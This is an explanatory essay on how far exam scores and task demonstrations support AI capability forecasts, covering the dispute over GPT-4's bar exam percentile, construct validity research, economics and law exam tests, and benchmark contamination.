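# Exam scores and task demonstrations as evidence for AI capability forecasts

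## What exam scores and task demonstrations are asked to show

Exam scores and task demonstrations are two common kinds of evidence about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, and people who forecast AI progress rely on both. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, presented both when it released its GPT-4 system on 14 March 2023. In its announcement, *GPT-4*, the company claimed "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks". Its leading example was a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. OpenAI placed GPT-4 around the top 10% of test takers and the older GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* later disputed GPT-4's placing.

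Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, listed 34 exam results with GPT-3.5's mark beside each. Four of them give the flavour:

| Exam | Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | out of 400 | 213 | 298 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 120–180 | 149 | 163 |
| SAT Math (college admission) | 200–800 | 590 | 700 |
| AP Calculus BC (college-level course in high school) | 1–5 | 1 | 4 |

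The gains were uneven. In AP English, GPT-4 did no better than its predecessor.

On the same day, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, demonstrated GPT-4 in a livestream. *OpenAI's GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things* (Capelouto, 2023) describes how he photographed a rough website design he had sketched in a notebook, and GPT-4 turned the photograph into web code. He also pasted in 16 pages of the US tax code and got an answer, with an explanation, to a complex tax question. CodePen, whose website Brockman used to run the code, cited a count of 1.5 million views in 20 hours. Viewers could not repeat the sketch demonstration themselves because OpenAI had not yet opened the image feature to the public.

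OpenAI hedged its claims at the time. In the same sentence where it announced human-level performance, it conceded that GPT-4 was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", and further down it warned that the system invented facts and made reasoning errors. It gave much less evidence about practical use than about exams. It wrote that GPT-4 had had "great impact" on its own support, sales, content moderation and programming, but gave no figures.

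### Models, benchmarks and forecasts

GPT-4 is a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word across a huge collection of documents, then adjusted it with human feedback so that it would answer questions the way users want. In *GPT-4 Developer Livestream* (2023), an unofficial transcript, Brockman explains that the model picked up its skills by learning to guess what comes next. Because nobody programmed in subjects such as contract law or calculus, developers learn what such a model can do largely by trying it out.

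A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One of the best known in 2023 was MMLU, which consists of about 14,000 multiple-choice problems in 57 subjects. An exam for humans becomes a benchmark once somebody gives it to several models and scores them all the same way. A model's capability is what it can do across a range of tasks, which is broader than its score on one test.

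The exam results from 2023 are now out of date. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit that runs to August 2026, lists MMLU among the benchmarks with records of corrections, replacements and ceilings on what they can still measure. Since 2023, researchers have added much longer practical tasks, such as replicating AI research.

An exam score measures how often a system succeeds across many questions, usually written by people who did not have the model in mind. A task demonstration shows that a system managed a task at least once, with a presenter who chose the task and could step in. In the livestream, Brockman both chose the tasks and stepped in. He opened by asking for a summary of an article in one sentence where every word began with the letter G. He explained that OpenAI's staff had each kept a favourite task to try on the model during training,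 and that this was the first at which GPT-4 succeeded where GPT-3.5 had never really done so. Later he had GPT-4 write a bot for the chat service Discord. The first version did not run, and he pasted the error messages back into the conversation until GPT-4 produced one that did. The demonstration still has value, because a working website is much closer to something people want than a correct multiple-choice answer is, and no multiple-choice exam could have shown that GPT-4 could make one from a photograph.

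A capability forecast is a claim about systems that don't exist yet or that nobody has tested. Costa argues that a forecast that gives a date needs more than scores. It also needs a precise target, a variable to track progress against (such as calendar time or training compute), and a rule for deciding when a system has crossed the threshold.

Few forecasts made in passing meet that standard. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), published some months before GPT-4 launched, is a typical example. GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of the questions correctly on a complete practice version of the exam's multiple-choice section, where guessing would have earned 25%. The paper concluded that a language model would pass that section "in the near future". The target is clear, and the section's passing mark provides a threshold, but the forecast has no date, so even though it can come true, it is hard to say when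 it would have been wrong.

OpenAI's launch also included a stricter kind of forecast that did not involve exams. Before training finished, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on a body of OpenAI's own code kept out of the training data. It extrapolated from models that had used 10,000 times less computing power. It also successfully predicted how often GPT-4 would pass a subset of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, from models that had used 1,000 times less. Both forecasts were narrow, since the small models and the large one shared a training method and the measure stayed the same throughout. Predicting the loss did not show how well GPT-4 would do a lawyer's work. OpenAI said that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of a task called hindsight neglect, on which models had been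 getting worse as they grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Four inferences between a result and a forecast

People who read a bar exam score usually want to know about lawyers' work, and about next year's model as much as this year's. To get there from the score they have to make four inferences, often without noticing:

1. The score reflects the system's ability on this test.
2. That ability is general, so it extends to other problems that call for the same knowledge or skill.
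3. The general ability carries over to real work.
4. The ability will go on growing at some rate, so that a later system will reach a given level by a given date.

Each of these inferences can fail even if the others hold. The bar exam is a useful example because people have publicly drawn, or at least relied on, all of them.

A score can be a sign of ability on the test, but it could also reflect luck or memorization. Luck is a poor explanation for GPT-3.5's 50.3%, which was twice the guessing rate. Memorization is more plausible, because a model trained on the questions, or close variants of them, may reproduce answers it could not work out. Researchers call this problem contamination. OpenAI acknowledged that a minority of the exam problems had appeared in GPT-4's training data, but said it believed the results were representative.

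Human exams mislead most easily about general ability. An examiner who gives a person 200 questions on law relies on the fact that people who can answer them can generally do much else, such as follow an argument or notice that a client's story does not add up. The exam can leave those abilities untested because humans who have the tested abilities tend to have them too. Nobody had established that this was true of language models, and the evidence available in 2022 and 2023 was mixed even on modest versions of the question. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported that GPT-3.5 reached a passing rate in two subjects, Evidence and Torts, but scored only 50.3% overall. OpenAI remarked that GPT-4 could make simple reasoning errors that "do not seem to comport with competence across so many domains". Specialists in testing would call this a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures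 the ability it is said to measure.

Soon after GPT-4's launch, its exam scores were used to support claims about real work. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* reported that GPT-4 had answered nearly 76% of the multiple-choice section correctly. It quoted Katz, one of the researchers who ran the test, who saw "the dawn of a major increase in potential capacity" and urged lawyers to learn the tools. That may well have been good advice, but the exam score is weak evidence for it, because the exam has no clients and no deadlines longer than a sitting. A study of lawyers using GPT-4 would have addressed the point directly.

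Exam scores are also used to show growth. Illinois Tech also reported that OpenAI's models had gone from zero on the multiple-choice section with GPT-2 to nearly 76% with GPT-4 in roughly four years. That is about 19 percentage points a year, a pace that would bring the score to 100% in about another fifteen months, so a percentage on a fixed test cannot measure growth for long. Random guessing on four-option questions earns 25%, so a model that scores zero has probably failed to give usable answers at all. If so, part of the rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4 reflects progress in responding to exam questions in the expected form, rather than progress in law.

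### What goes into a score

The inference from a score to ability on the test looks like the safest of the four, and even there a good deal can come between the two. Costa writes the relation as an equation. In simplified form:

> observed score = *f*(ability; test and version, prompt or scaffold, effort, grader) + chance

The letter *f* stands for a function whose exact form need not be known. Costa describes the equation as an accounting identity, a list of everything that could have changed the number, and does not fit it to data.

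The test and its version matter because the same model scores differently on different questions. MMLU-Pro, the successor to MMLU, has a different selection of questions, different answer options and heavier demands on reasoning. If a model scores 80% on MMLU and 60% on MMLU-Pro, the lower score does not mean that the model has become worse.

A prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model, including any instructions and worked examples. GPT-3.5 scored 50.3% on the bar questions with the best prompt and settings that the study tried, so its typical score was a little lower. A scaffold (some researchers say harness) is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. Brockman did a scaffold's job by hand when he ran the Discord bot, copied the error messages and pasted them back to the model. Without those steps, the bot would not have started.

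Effort means how much computing the tester allows, which may be used for longer answers or more attempts. In the bar study, GPT-3.5 also ranked its answers. The correct one was among its top two choices 71% of the time and among its top three 88% of the time, so allowing two tries at each question would have raised its score from 50.3% to 71%. Elicitation is researchers' term for choosing prompts, examples, tools and computing effort to get a system's best performance.

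The choice of grader matters a great deal for essays but little for multiple-choice questions. Testers now often use another language model to grade answers, and Costa cites work in which the same answers received different scores when researchers changed the grading model.

The effect of chance on exam scores is easy to underrate. A system with an even chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly will average 50, but in more than a third of sittings it will score at least five points above or below that by chance alone. If two models each take such a test once, a four-point gap between them is weak evidence that either is better.

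Costa's full version also attaches a date to the ability, because a model can change while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's launch page, developers who asked for "gpt-4" would automatically receive newer versions as the company made them, unless they specified the March release, which OpenAI promised to support only until June. Two testers could follow the same procedure a few months apart and test different models without knowing it.

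Ability is the only term that nobody observes directly. Costa allows that it may have several dimensions, and the launch results give some support for this. With GPT-4, the calculus score rose from 1 to 4, while the English score did not change. Treating "the ability of GPT-4" as one quantity means averaging over such differences, and the average depends on which exams are included.

The equation is useful for comparing two models. The difference between their scores is a difference in ability, give or take chance, only if every other term on the right-hand side is the same for both. Achiam and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differently on GSM-8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4 may well have been better at arithmetic, but an unknown part of its lead came from the difference in prompts.

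## What a human exam grade means when a machine earns it

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in around the top 10% on a bar exam depends on both its score and the group of people it was compared with. Researchers have since disputed the choice of group and part of the score.

### How 297 points became the 90th percentile

The Uniform Bar Exam lasts twelve hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Multiple-choice questions account for 200 points, six essays for 120, and two drafting exercises for 80. In the drafting exercises, candidates write something like a legal memo using only the materials in the test booklet. The Illinois Tech team tested an early version of GPT-4 and credited it with 157 points for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the drafting exercises, for a total of 297. OpenAI reported 298. States that use the exam set their passing marks between 260 and 273, so on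 this count GPT-4 could have passed in any of them.

The source of the percentile is less clear. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report cites no source for its figure. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to trace it in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*. He found that a footnote in the Illinois Tech team's first draft said GPT-4 would approach the 90th percentile on a chart available online. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar bar exam, and a score of 300 falls at the 90th percentile on the chart for February 2019. The original researchers had used that sitting, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023).

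February matters because most people who sit the exam then have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. On the Illinois charts the median February candidate scored about 264, against about 282 in July. Martínez worked out where GPT-4's score would fall among July candidates, and then among two groups that he considered fairer still: people taking the exam for the first time, and first-timers who passed. His approximate percentiles were these:

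| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The two lower rows are estimates, because nobody publishes score distributions for first-timers alone. Martínez assumed a bell curve. He doubled the official first-timer average on the multiple-choice section to get an average of 287.6 for the whole exam, and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate and passing mark. The overall figure in the last row then follows by arithmetic. About 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common passing mark, and about 62% score below GPT-4. So of every 100 first-timers 69 pass, and 31 of those 69, or 45%, score lower than GPT-4 did. (The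 paper's abstract puts this figure at 48%.)

The same raw score put GPT-4 ahead of nine in ten people in one group of test takers and fewer than half in another. The February figure is accurate for the people who took the exam then. But a reader who sees "top 10% of test takers" will picture an ordinary law graduate, and the average first-time taker scored only about ten points lower than GPT-4.

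Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito, the original researchers, told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and thought it conservative. They said they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with people who took the exam before the Covid-19 pandemic, which anecdotal evidence suggested had harmed law students' learning. Neither point addresses the complaint about February. Katz and Bommarito did agree with Martínez that any conversion from scores to percentiles is rough as long as the examiners don't publish the score distributions.

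The essay marks are also open to doubt. Official graders are trained, follow detailed guidelines and practise on a common set of essays. The Illinois Tech team used two of its own members, a law professor and a practising attorney, who agreed on a mark for each answer by comparing it with sample answers that state bars publish as "good". Martínez objects that nobody knows what marks those samples received. The team also gave GPT-4 each essay question one part at a time, because this produced more detailed answers. It acknowledged that it could not replicate the official process, but said it had tried to mark conservatively. It also showed selected answers to colleagues, who gave them the same marks or higher.

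GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the written sections and received 140 of the 200 available points, the same 70%. Real examiners rescale written marks to match the average and spread of the multiple-choice section, so it is hard to know how many points a 4.2 would have earned in a real exam. If the two graders had given half a mark less on average, GPT-4 would have lost about 17 points and fallen from the 62nd percentile among first-timers to roughly the 41st. The pass is much less sensitive to the grading, since GPT-4 would have failed in the strictest state only if its written average had dropped below about 3.5.

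Percentiles are also a poor measure of growth. On the February chart, raising a score from 260 to 300 moves a candidate from the 44th percentile to the 90th, but the next 40 points add fewer than ten percentile points. A model that improves at a steady rate will therefore seem to overtake human candidates suddenly and then stall. GPT-4's reported gain of about 80 percentile points over GPT-3.5 on the bar exam was twice its gain on the law school admission test, and part of that difference comes from where the two models fell on the curve. The raw bar exam scores, 213 for GPT-3.5 and 298 for GPT-4, are a better basis for extrapolation.

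### Why an exam can stand in for competence in people

A human candidate reaches the bar exam after at least seven years of higher education, including a law degree. By then teachers have seen the candidate do research, argue a case and hand in work on time, so examiners can leave most of that untested. GPT-4 got its exam result without this education, so the result doesn't come with the same evidence of those other skills.

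Psychologists have a more general reason for trusting short tests, which is that people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in others. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes the theory most often used to support such tests, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in three layers. The bottom layer consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and the middle layer consists of broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory. At the top is a single general factor, called *g*, which the theory uses to explain why the broad abilities are correlated. Psychologists still argue about what *g* is, or whether it is anything more than a convenient summary, but the correlation is enough to let an examiner learn something about a person's memory by testing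 their reasoning.

Even for people, the bar exam is a fairly loose proxy for how well someone will practice law. Martínez points out that it covers a generic version of American law that is not the law of any state, and that its multiple-choice questions bear little resemblance to the work lawyers do.

### Whether the link holds for models

In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a language model's tested skills are not linked to its untested ones. Even if the model never saw the exact exam questions, its vast training text will have included many similar ones, so it can often answer with much shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. It may then have little to draw on when a client brings a problem created by a new technology or a court ruling from last week. In their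 view, professional exams add to the problem because they reward subject knowledge, which is what models are best at, over practical skill. They credit the linguist Emily Bender with the point that tests designed for humans lack construct validity for bots.

The bar results offer some support for this, because GPT-4's strengths and weaknesses don't closely match those of students. In practice data from the bar examiners, students answer 71% of questions correctly in torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, which makes it one of their best subjects. It was GPT-4's second worst, at 64.9%. Evidence is one of the students' weaker subjects, at 65%, but GPT-4 scored 85.2%. When the Illinois Tech team had the model rank the four options for each question, it put the correct answer last on roughly 15% of the torts questions. Seven subjects from one exam are limited evidence, but they do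 show that a human average can mislead about a model's particular gaps.

A defender of exam scores can reply that models have something like a *g* of their own. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and one dominant factor accounts for much of the variation in large tables of results. Forecasters rely on this correlation when they combine many benchmarks into a single latent capability score for each system. If a high bar score usually comes with high scores in mathematics, coding and medicine, it is some evidence about abilities the bar exam doesn't test.

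In the University of Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) accepts that the dominant factor exists but doubts that it measures a general ability. Kearns argues that models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) do better at almost everything, so a factor that summarizes performance on many benchmarks ranks models largely by size. Similarly, if a school gave a dozen tests to children aged five to fifteen, the scores would correlate strongly whatever the tests were about, because older children do better on all of them. That correlation would not show that ten-year-olds who spell well also tend to climb well.

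A general factor is most useful for comparing models that are far apart in ability. It is much less useful for comparing two rivals released in the same month, which is often the comparison people care about. The bar results are a small example. GPT-4 beat both of its predecessors in all seven subjects. ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 were much closer in overall score, and ChatGPT led in four subjects while GPT-3.5 led in three.

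The reply also leaves part of the objection unanswered. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that any two exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a professional's work. If they are right, scores on different exams should correlate strongly even for a model that is useless for professional work. The correlation is good evidence that ability extends from one test to another, but only studies of real work can show whether it extends beyond tests.

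### Two ways to test what a benchmark measures

Construct validity is an old concern in psychology. Personality and intelligence can't be measured directly, so psychologists had to work out how to tell whether a questionnaire or test measures what it is meant to measure. Kearns and Freiesleben both want AI researchers to borrow from that work, but they draw on different parts of it.

Kearns's thesis takes a large set of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and tries to recover a small number of capabilities that could have produced them. Researchers already had two kinds of statistical model for this. Social scientists used latent factor models, developed for people, which treat each benchmark score as the result of a few hidden abilities plus some measurement error. These models leave out the size of the AI system, because people have nothing equivalent.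 Computer scientists used scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as systems grow, but the version Kearns examines doesn't allow for measurement error, so it treats mislabelled answers and other accidents in the data as signs of ability.

Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two in a chain:

> model size → capabilities → benchmark scores (with measurement error)

Size affects a score only through the capabilities, so the capabilities no longer have to serve as a measure of size too. Kearns reports that the new model fits the data better than latent factor models do on measures that penalize needless complexity, and that the suspicious dominant factor disappears. Kearns also reports that it predicts scores more accurately than the scaling-law approach on tasks held back when fitting it. The prediction result is more persuasive, because a model that fits old data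 well for bad reasons is less likely to predict new results accurately. The held-back tasks were still benchmark tasks, though, so the result shows that the estimated capabilities carry over to another test but not whether they carry over to a job.

Freiesleben, a philosopher, starts from the meaning of words such as "reasoning". He considers three accounts of what makes a test valid. On the causal account, the ability must exist inside the test taker and cause the score. He thinks this standard is too demanding for language models. Researchers who study their inner workings have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning in general. On the inferential account, a test is valid if the evidence justifies a particular use of the score, such as a law firm's decision to let a model draft contracts. Freiesleben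 finds this sensible, but objects that it explains little about what the ability is.

He prefers the oldest of the three, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. They defined an ability by its place in a "nomological network", a set of stated relations between that ability, other abilities and observable behaviour. Under this definition, a claim that a test measures reasoning implies predictions about which other results should correlate with its scores and which should not. If the predictions fail, either the test or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben wants researchers to write down the network first, then design tests for narrow tasks, and only then combine those tests to support a claim about a broad capability. He thinks they usually do the reverse. They build a "reasoning" benchmark from whatever data is available and assume it measures reasoning.

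Such a check could have given people reason to look harder at GPT-4's 90th percentile on the bar exam. Half the exam's points are for writing, so anyone who drew up a network for it would expect a top candidate to do well on other writing tests. But Martínez notes that GPT-4 scored around the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate school admission test, between the 14th and 44th on AP English Language, and between the 8th and 22nd on AP English Literature. He eventually estimated that GPT-4 scored at the 42nd percentile on the written part of the bar exam, which fits its other writing results much better.

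Freiesleben suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory as a starting network, but it describes people, and he grants that abilities in a language model may fit together quite differently. He argues that people who hear that a model can "reason" will assume the human meaning anyway, so researchers should check whether it applies. This seems right, but it makes a failed prediction ambiguous. The benchmark might be bad, or the model might be good at reasoning and bad at something that always comes with it in people.

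The two proposals fit together reasonably well. Kearns has a way to extract capabilities from scores and test them on new tasks, but it needs an account of what the capabilities are and what should follow from having them. Freiesleben's network would supply that account. The network is also much easier to test on models than on people, because a researcher can run the same model on hundreds of tests, while a person would get tired.

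### Economics exams with opposite results

Freiesleben warns of construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out part of the ability it is named for. The exams that economists gave OpenAI's models in 2023 showed how much this can matter.

ChatGPT scored at the 91st percentile for microeconomics and the 99th for macroeconomics on the Test of Understanding in College Economics, a standard multiple-choice test in the United States (University of Melbourne, *ChatGPT aces test of understanding in college economics*). The comparison group was students who had just finished an introductory course, according to the Civitas Institute. The economist Bryan Caplan reported in Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 also earned an A on his midterm.

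Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, got a very different result with nine ten-point questions from recent final exams in his second-year course. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (The Big Questions, 2023), he gave ChatGPT a score of 0 out of 90 and GPT-4 a score of 4.

His question about fruit shows why. A monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears, at the same price. You would enjoy either equally, and you care about society as a whole. Which should you buy? GPT-4 chose the pear and explained that competitive markets are efficient and monopolies are not. That is the textbook view of markets, but the question is about one piece of fruit. A competitive seller's price equals the cost of producing one more pear, while a monopolist charges more than it costs to produce one more apple. Since the prices are the same, the apple must have used fewer resources,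 so the right answer is the apple.

Another question described a country of identical people, 100 of whom queue each day for raspberries at a controlled price. The government gives them free coffee, which costs $1 a cup to provide and is worth 75 cents a cup to them. GPT-4 subtracted the value from the cost and put the social cost at $25. Landsburg's answer is $100, because free coffee makes queuing more attractive. More people join the queue, or the same people get up earlier, until the extra trouble cancels out the benefit of the coffee.

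GPT-4 also swapped two pricing rules. When grocery stores merged into a monopoly, it set their price equal to marginal cost, as a competitive firm would. When a diner could charge customers for entry as well as for burgers, GPT-4 applied the ordinary monopoly rule to the burgers, though the diner should have priced them at marginal cost.

GPT-4's grade of 4 out of 90 is very low, but it has weaknesses of its own as evidence. Landsburg's post gives no student marks for comparison, so we can't tell how a typical student would have done on these nine questions. He accidentally left a condition out of the grocery question and had to correct the arithmetic in his own answer. One commenter, Sebastian Kranz, constructed a version of the coffee problem in which the queue does not grow at all. Landsburg replied that people would find some other way to compete for places, though he agreed with another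 commenter that the cost would be $25 if nobody expected the coffee. These arguments concern only a few marks, and they don't make GPT-4's answer about fruit correct.

A more serious challenge came from a commenter who told GPT-4 to answer a question as Steven Landsburg would and got what Landsburg called "a good correct answer." Landsburg was only mildly impressed, because a policymaker wants to know what is true and has no use for a machine that must first be told whose opinion to imitate. That is a fair complaint about GPT-4 as an adviser, but the episode is still evidence that GPT-4 is more capable than a score of zero suggests, since it could produce the right answer under one instruction.

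So the same chatbot, or versions of it a few months apart, scored near the top on one economics test and got zero on another. The standard test mostly checks whether a student has absorbed the principles, while Landsburg writes questions where the familiar principle leads to the wrong answer. A student in the 99th percentile on the standard test can usually answer some of Landsburg's questions, but ChatGPT did not, which is the sort of broken link that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

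Landsburg also drew a forecast from his result, writing that his students could stop worrying that an AI program would outstrip them "anytime soon". When the commenter Matthew Barnett pressed him, he retreated to a claim that was much easier to defend. He said he was close to agnostic about what AI would be able to do in 2028, but had learned a good deal about what it couldn't do in 2023.

There is little evidence of how later models do on this exam. In March 2024, Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg's Economics Exam* described how Claude 3 Opus, a leading model from Anthropic, answered some of the questions, but gave no total score. On the fruit question, with the apples and pears switched, Claude made the same mistake as GPT-4. After several rounds of leading questions, it produced a correct and clearly written proof, but the post pointed out that this is little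 help to someone who doesn't already know the answer.

Later in 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. Readers of Econlib reported that o1 correctly answered a different trick question in economics that a smaller OpenAI model had missed even after several hints. That suggests the weakness was already shrinking, though one question is very little evidence. The weakness was still present in 2026. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam and found that adding an irrelevant detail to a problem made them get it wrong more often and also rate it as easier. They still wrote a coherent explanation that led to their wrong answer. A human examiner who takes fluent working as a sign of understanding would struggle to notice the weakness.

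### Law finals at Maryland

Professors at the University of Maryland's law school ran a test that avoids some of the bar exam's problems. In spring 2025 they gave their final exams to o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, and graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. They could compare the model directly with people who took the same exams, without relying on a percentile chart, and they grade such essays as part of their jobs. The model's grades ranged from A+ to B.

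Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and their colleagues repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5 and a higher reasoning setting. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* reports two grades of A+, five lower grades in the A range and one B+ across eight exams. They called these results good but "far short of superhuman". A year of progress had made no noticeable difference, and on some measures GPT-5.5 may have done worse than o3.

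They attribute two of o3's lowest grades to causes other than weak legal reasoning. One reflected a human error. The other was in administrative law, where o3 did not know that the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, which had required judges to defer to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. If a student missed that decision, the most important reading of the course, a professor could reasonably infer a good deal about the student's habits. o3's grade mostly reflects that its training data ended before the decision.

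The paper suggests that the flat result may be part of a wider plateau on legal benchmarks, but acknowledges that it may also be noise in a small sample. With only eight exams, one professor's view of one essay noticeably affects the overall result. The class also changes every year, and on a curve an identical answer gets a lower grade in a stronger class. A grade ceiling explains only part of the flat result, because six of GPT-5.5's eight grades were below A+, which left it a little room to improve on most of the exams.

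The argument that GPT-5.5 may have done worse also depends on excusing o3's two low grades, which is reasonable only if someone looks equally hard for an excuse for the B+. These excuses matter for any forecast built on the grades. For example, a newer model trained on more recent text would know that *Chevron* had been overruled, so its administrative law grade would rise without any improvement in its legal reasoning.

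## Questions seen in training and faulty questions

More recent training text may contain the exam itself as well as the latest court rulings. A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score higher without being any more capable. Mistakes in a test mostly lower scores, because a faulty answer key marks some correct answers wrong. Both problems can affect the same benchmark and partly cancel out, so a forecaster has to check for each separately.

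### How test questions get into training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, where researchers publish most benchmarks and people post past exams and worked solutions. A developer can therefore train on a test without meaning to.

In the simplest case, a model's training data contains exact copies of test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error. Most companies keep their training data secret, so it is not known whether Olmo is unusual.

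A paraphrased question is harder to find in training data than an exact copy. One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo's training data contained a different program that did the same thing. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one equivalent for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems they took from Codeforces, a programming contest website. They searched only 1% of the data from the first and largest stage of training, so the Codeforces figure is probably too low.

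A model can also get heavy practice on questions nearly identical to the test without seeing any of the test itself. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls this distributional contamination, and it is the reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave for expecting shallow reasoning on exams. The sign is that the model solves new word problems but fails when somebody renames the characters or adds an irrelevant clause. Similar practice is usually considered legitimate study when students work through hundreds of past papers. It is a fault only if someone takes the score as evidence about problems unlike the practice material, which forecasters often do.

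### What seen questions add to a score

If a model has seen some of a test's questions, its score is a weighted average:

> *S* = *c*·*m* + (1 − *c*)·*a*

Here *S* is the score, *c* is the share of questions the model has seen, *m* is its accuracy on those, and *a* is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model has seen 30% of the questions and gets 95% of those and 60% of the rest right. It scores 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.705, or 70.5%, which is 10.5 points more than it would score on new questions.

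A forecaster wants to know *a*, and can solve for it:

> *a* = (*S* − *c*·*m*) / (1 − *c*) = (0.705 − 0.285) / 0.7 = 0.6

Outsiders usually know only *S*. If the model had seen 10% of the questions, the same score would imply 68% accuracy on new ones, compared with 46% if it had seen half.

The inflation, *S* − *a*, equals *c*(*m* − *a*), so it shrinks as a model improves. A model that gets 90% of new questions right gains only 1.5 points from having seen 30% of the test. So a strong model may have seen the test even if its score shows little inflation.

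The formula treats seen and unseen questions as equally hard, and it does not give a value for *m*. Several experiments from 2026 suggest how much exposure to test questions can raise scores. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that included up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Ten copies made little difference, but at around 100 copies accuracy jumped to the ceiling. The scores fell back to roughly zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had learned no mathematics. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than any leading system. Larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies, but training on more fresh text reduced the gain.

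Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. This training made the models score an average of 19 points higher on the original wording than on a paraphrase. After a single pass through the questions, the difference was about 6 points.

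Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, isolated the effect of exposure more strictly. He wrote multiple-choice programming tasks that nobody could solve without a private fact, then trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. Forecasters can't simply subtract these figures from an MMLU score, because a model can partly work out the answers to most real test questions.

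Spiesberger and colleagues tried to copy realistic conditions by mixing reworded versions of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form, into the training data of three models at about the rate they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo's data. Accuracy on the other half of MuSR was 10 to 11 points higher than with clean data. In one of the three models, part of that gap arose because the version trained on clean data got worse. Even so, the result undermines the formula's assumption that seeing some questions leaves accuracy on the others unchanged. A forecaster who knew *c* and *m* exactly could solve for *a* and still overstate ability outside the benchmark.

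### Searching the training data

OpenAI checked GPT-4's exams for contamination in four steps:

1. It removed all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training documents, leaving only letters and numbers.
2. It picked three random strings of 50 characters from each question, or used the whole question if it was shorter than that.
3. It counted a question as contaminated if any of the strings appeared in a training document.
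4. It threw out the contaminated questions and worked out the score again.

Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* added up the results in OpenAI's tables from its check for exam questions that appeared in GPT-4's training data. The check flagged 13.2% of roughly 4,100 questions. It flagged 39% of the LSAT questions, and excluding those raised GPT-4's score from 163 to 167.

Kaitchup objects that a bar exam question can contain 1,500 such strings, of which OpenAI looked at three. The objection matters only for partial copies, because any string from the question would match a complete copy. If a tenth of a question's text had appeared in training, three random strings would miss it 73% of the time. Kaitchup also points out that OpenAI did not search the human feedback it used in the last stage of training. OpenAI explained that this stage had raised the average exam score by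 only 0.3 points.

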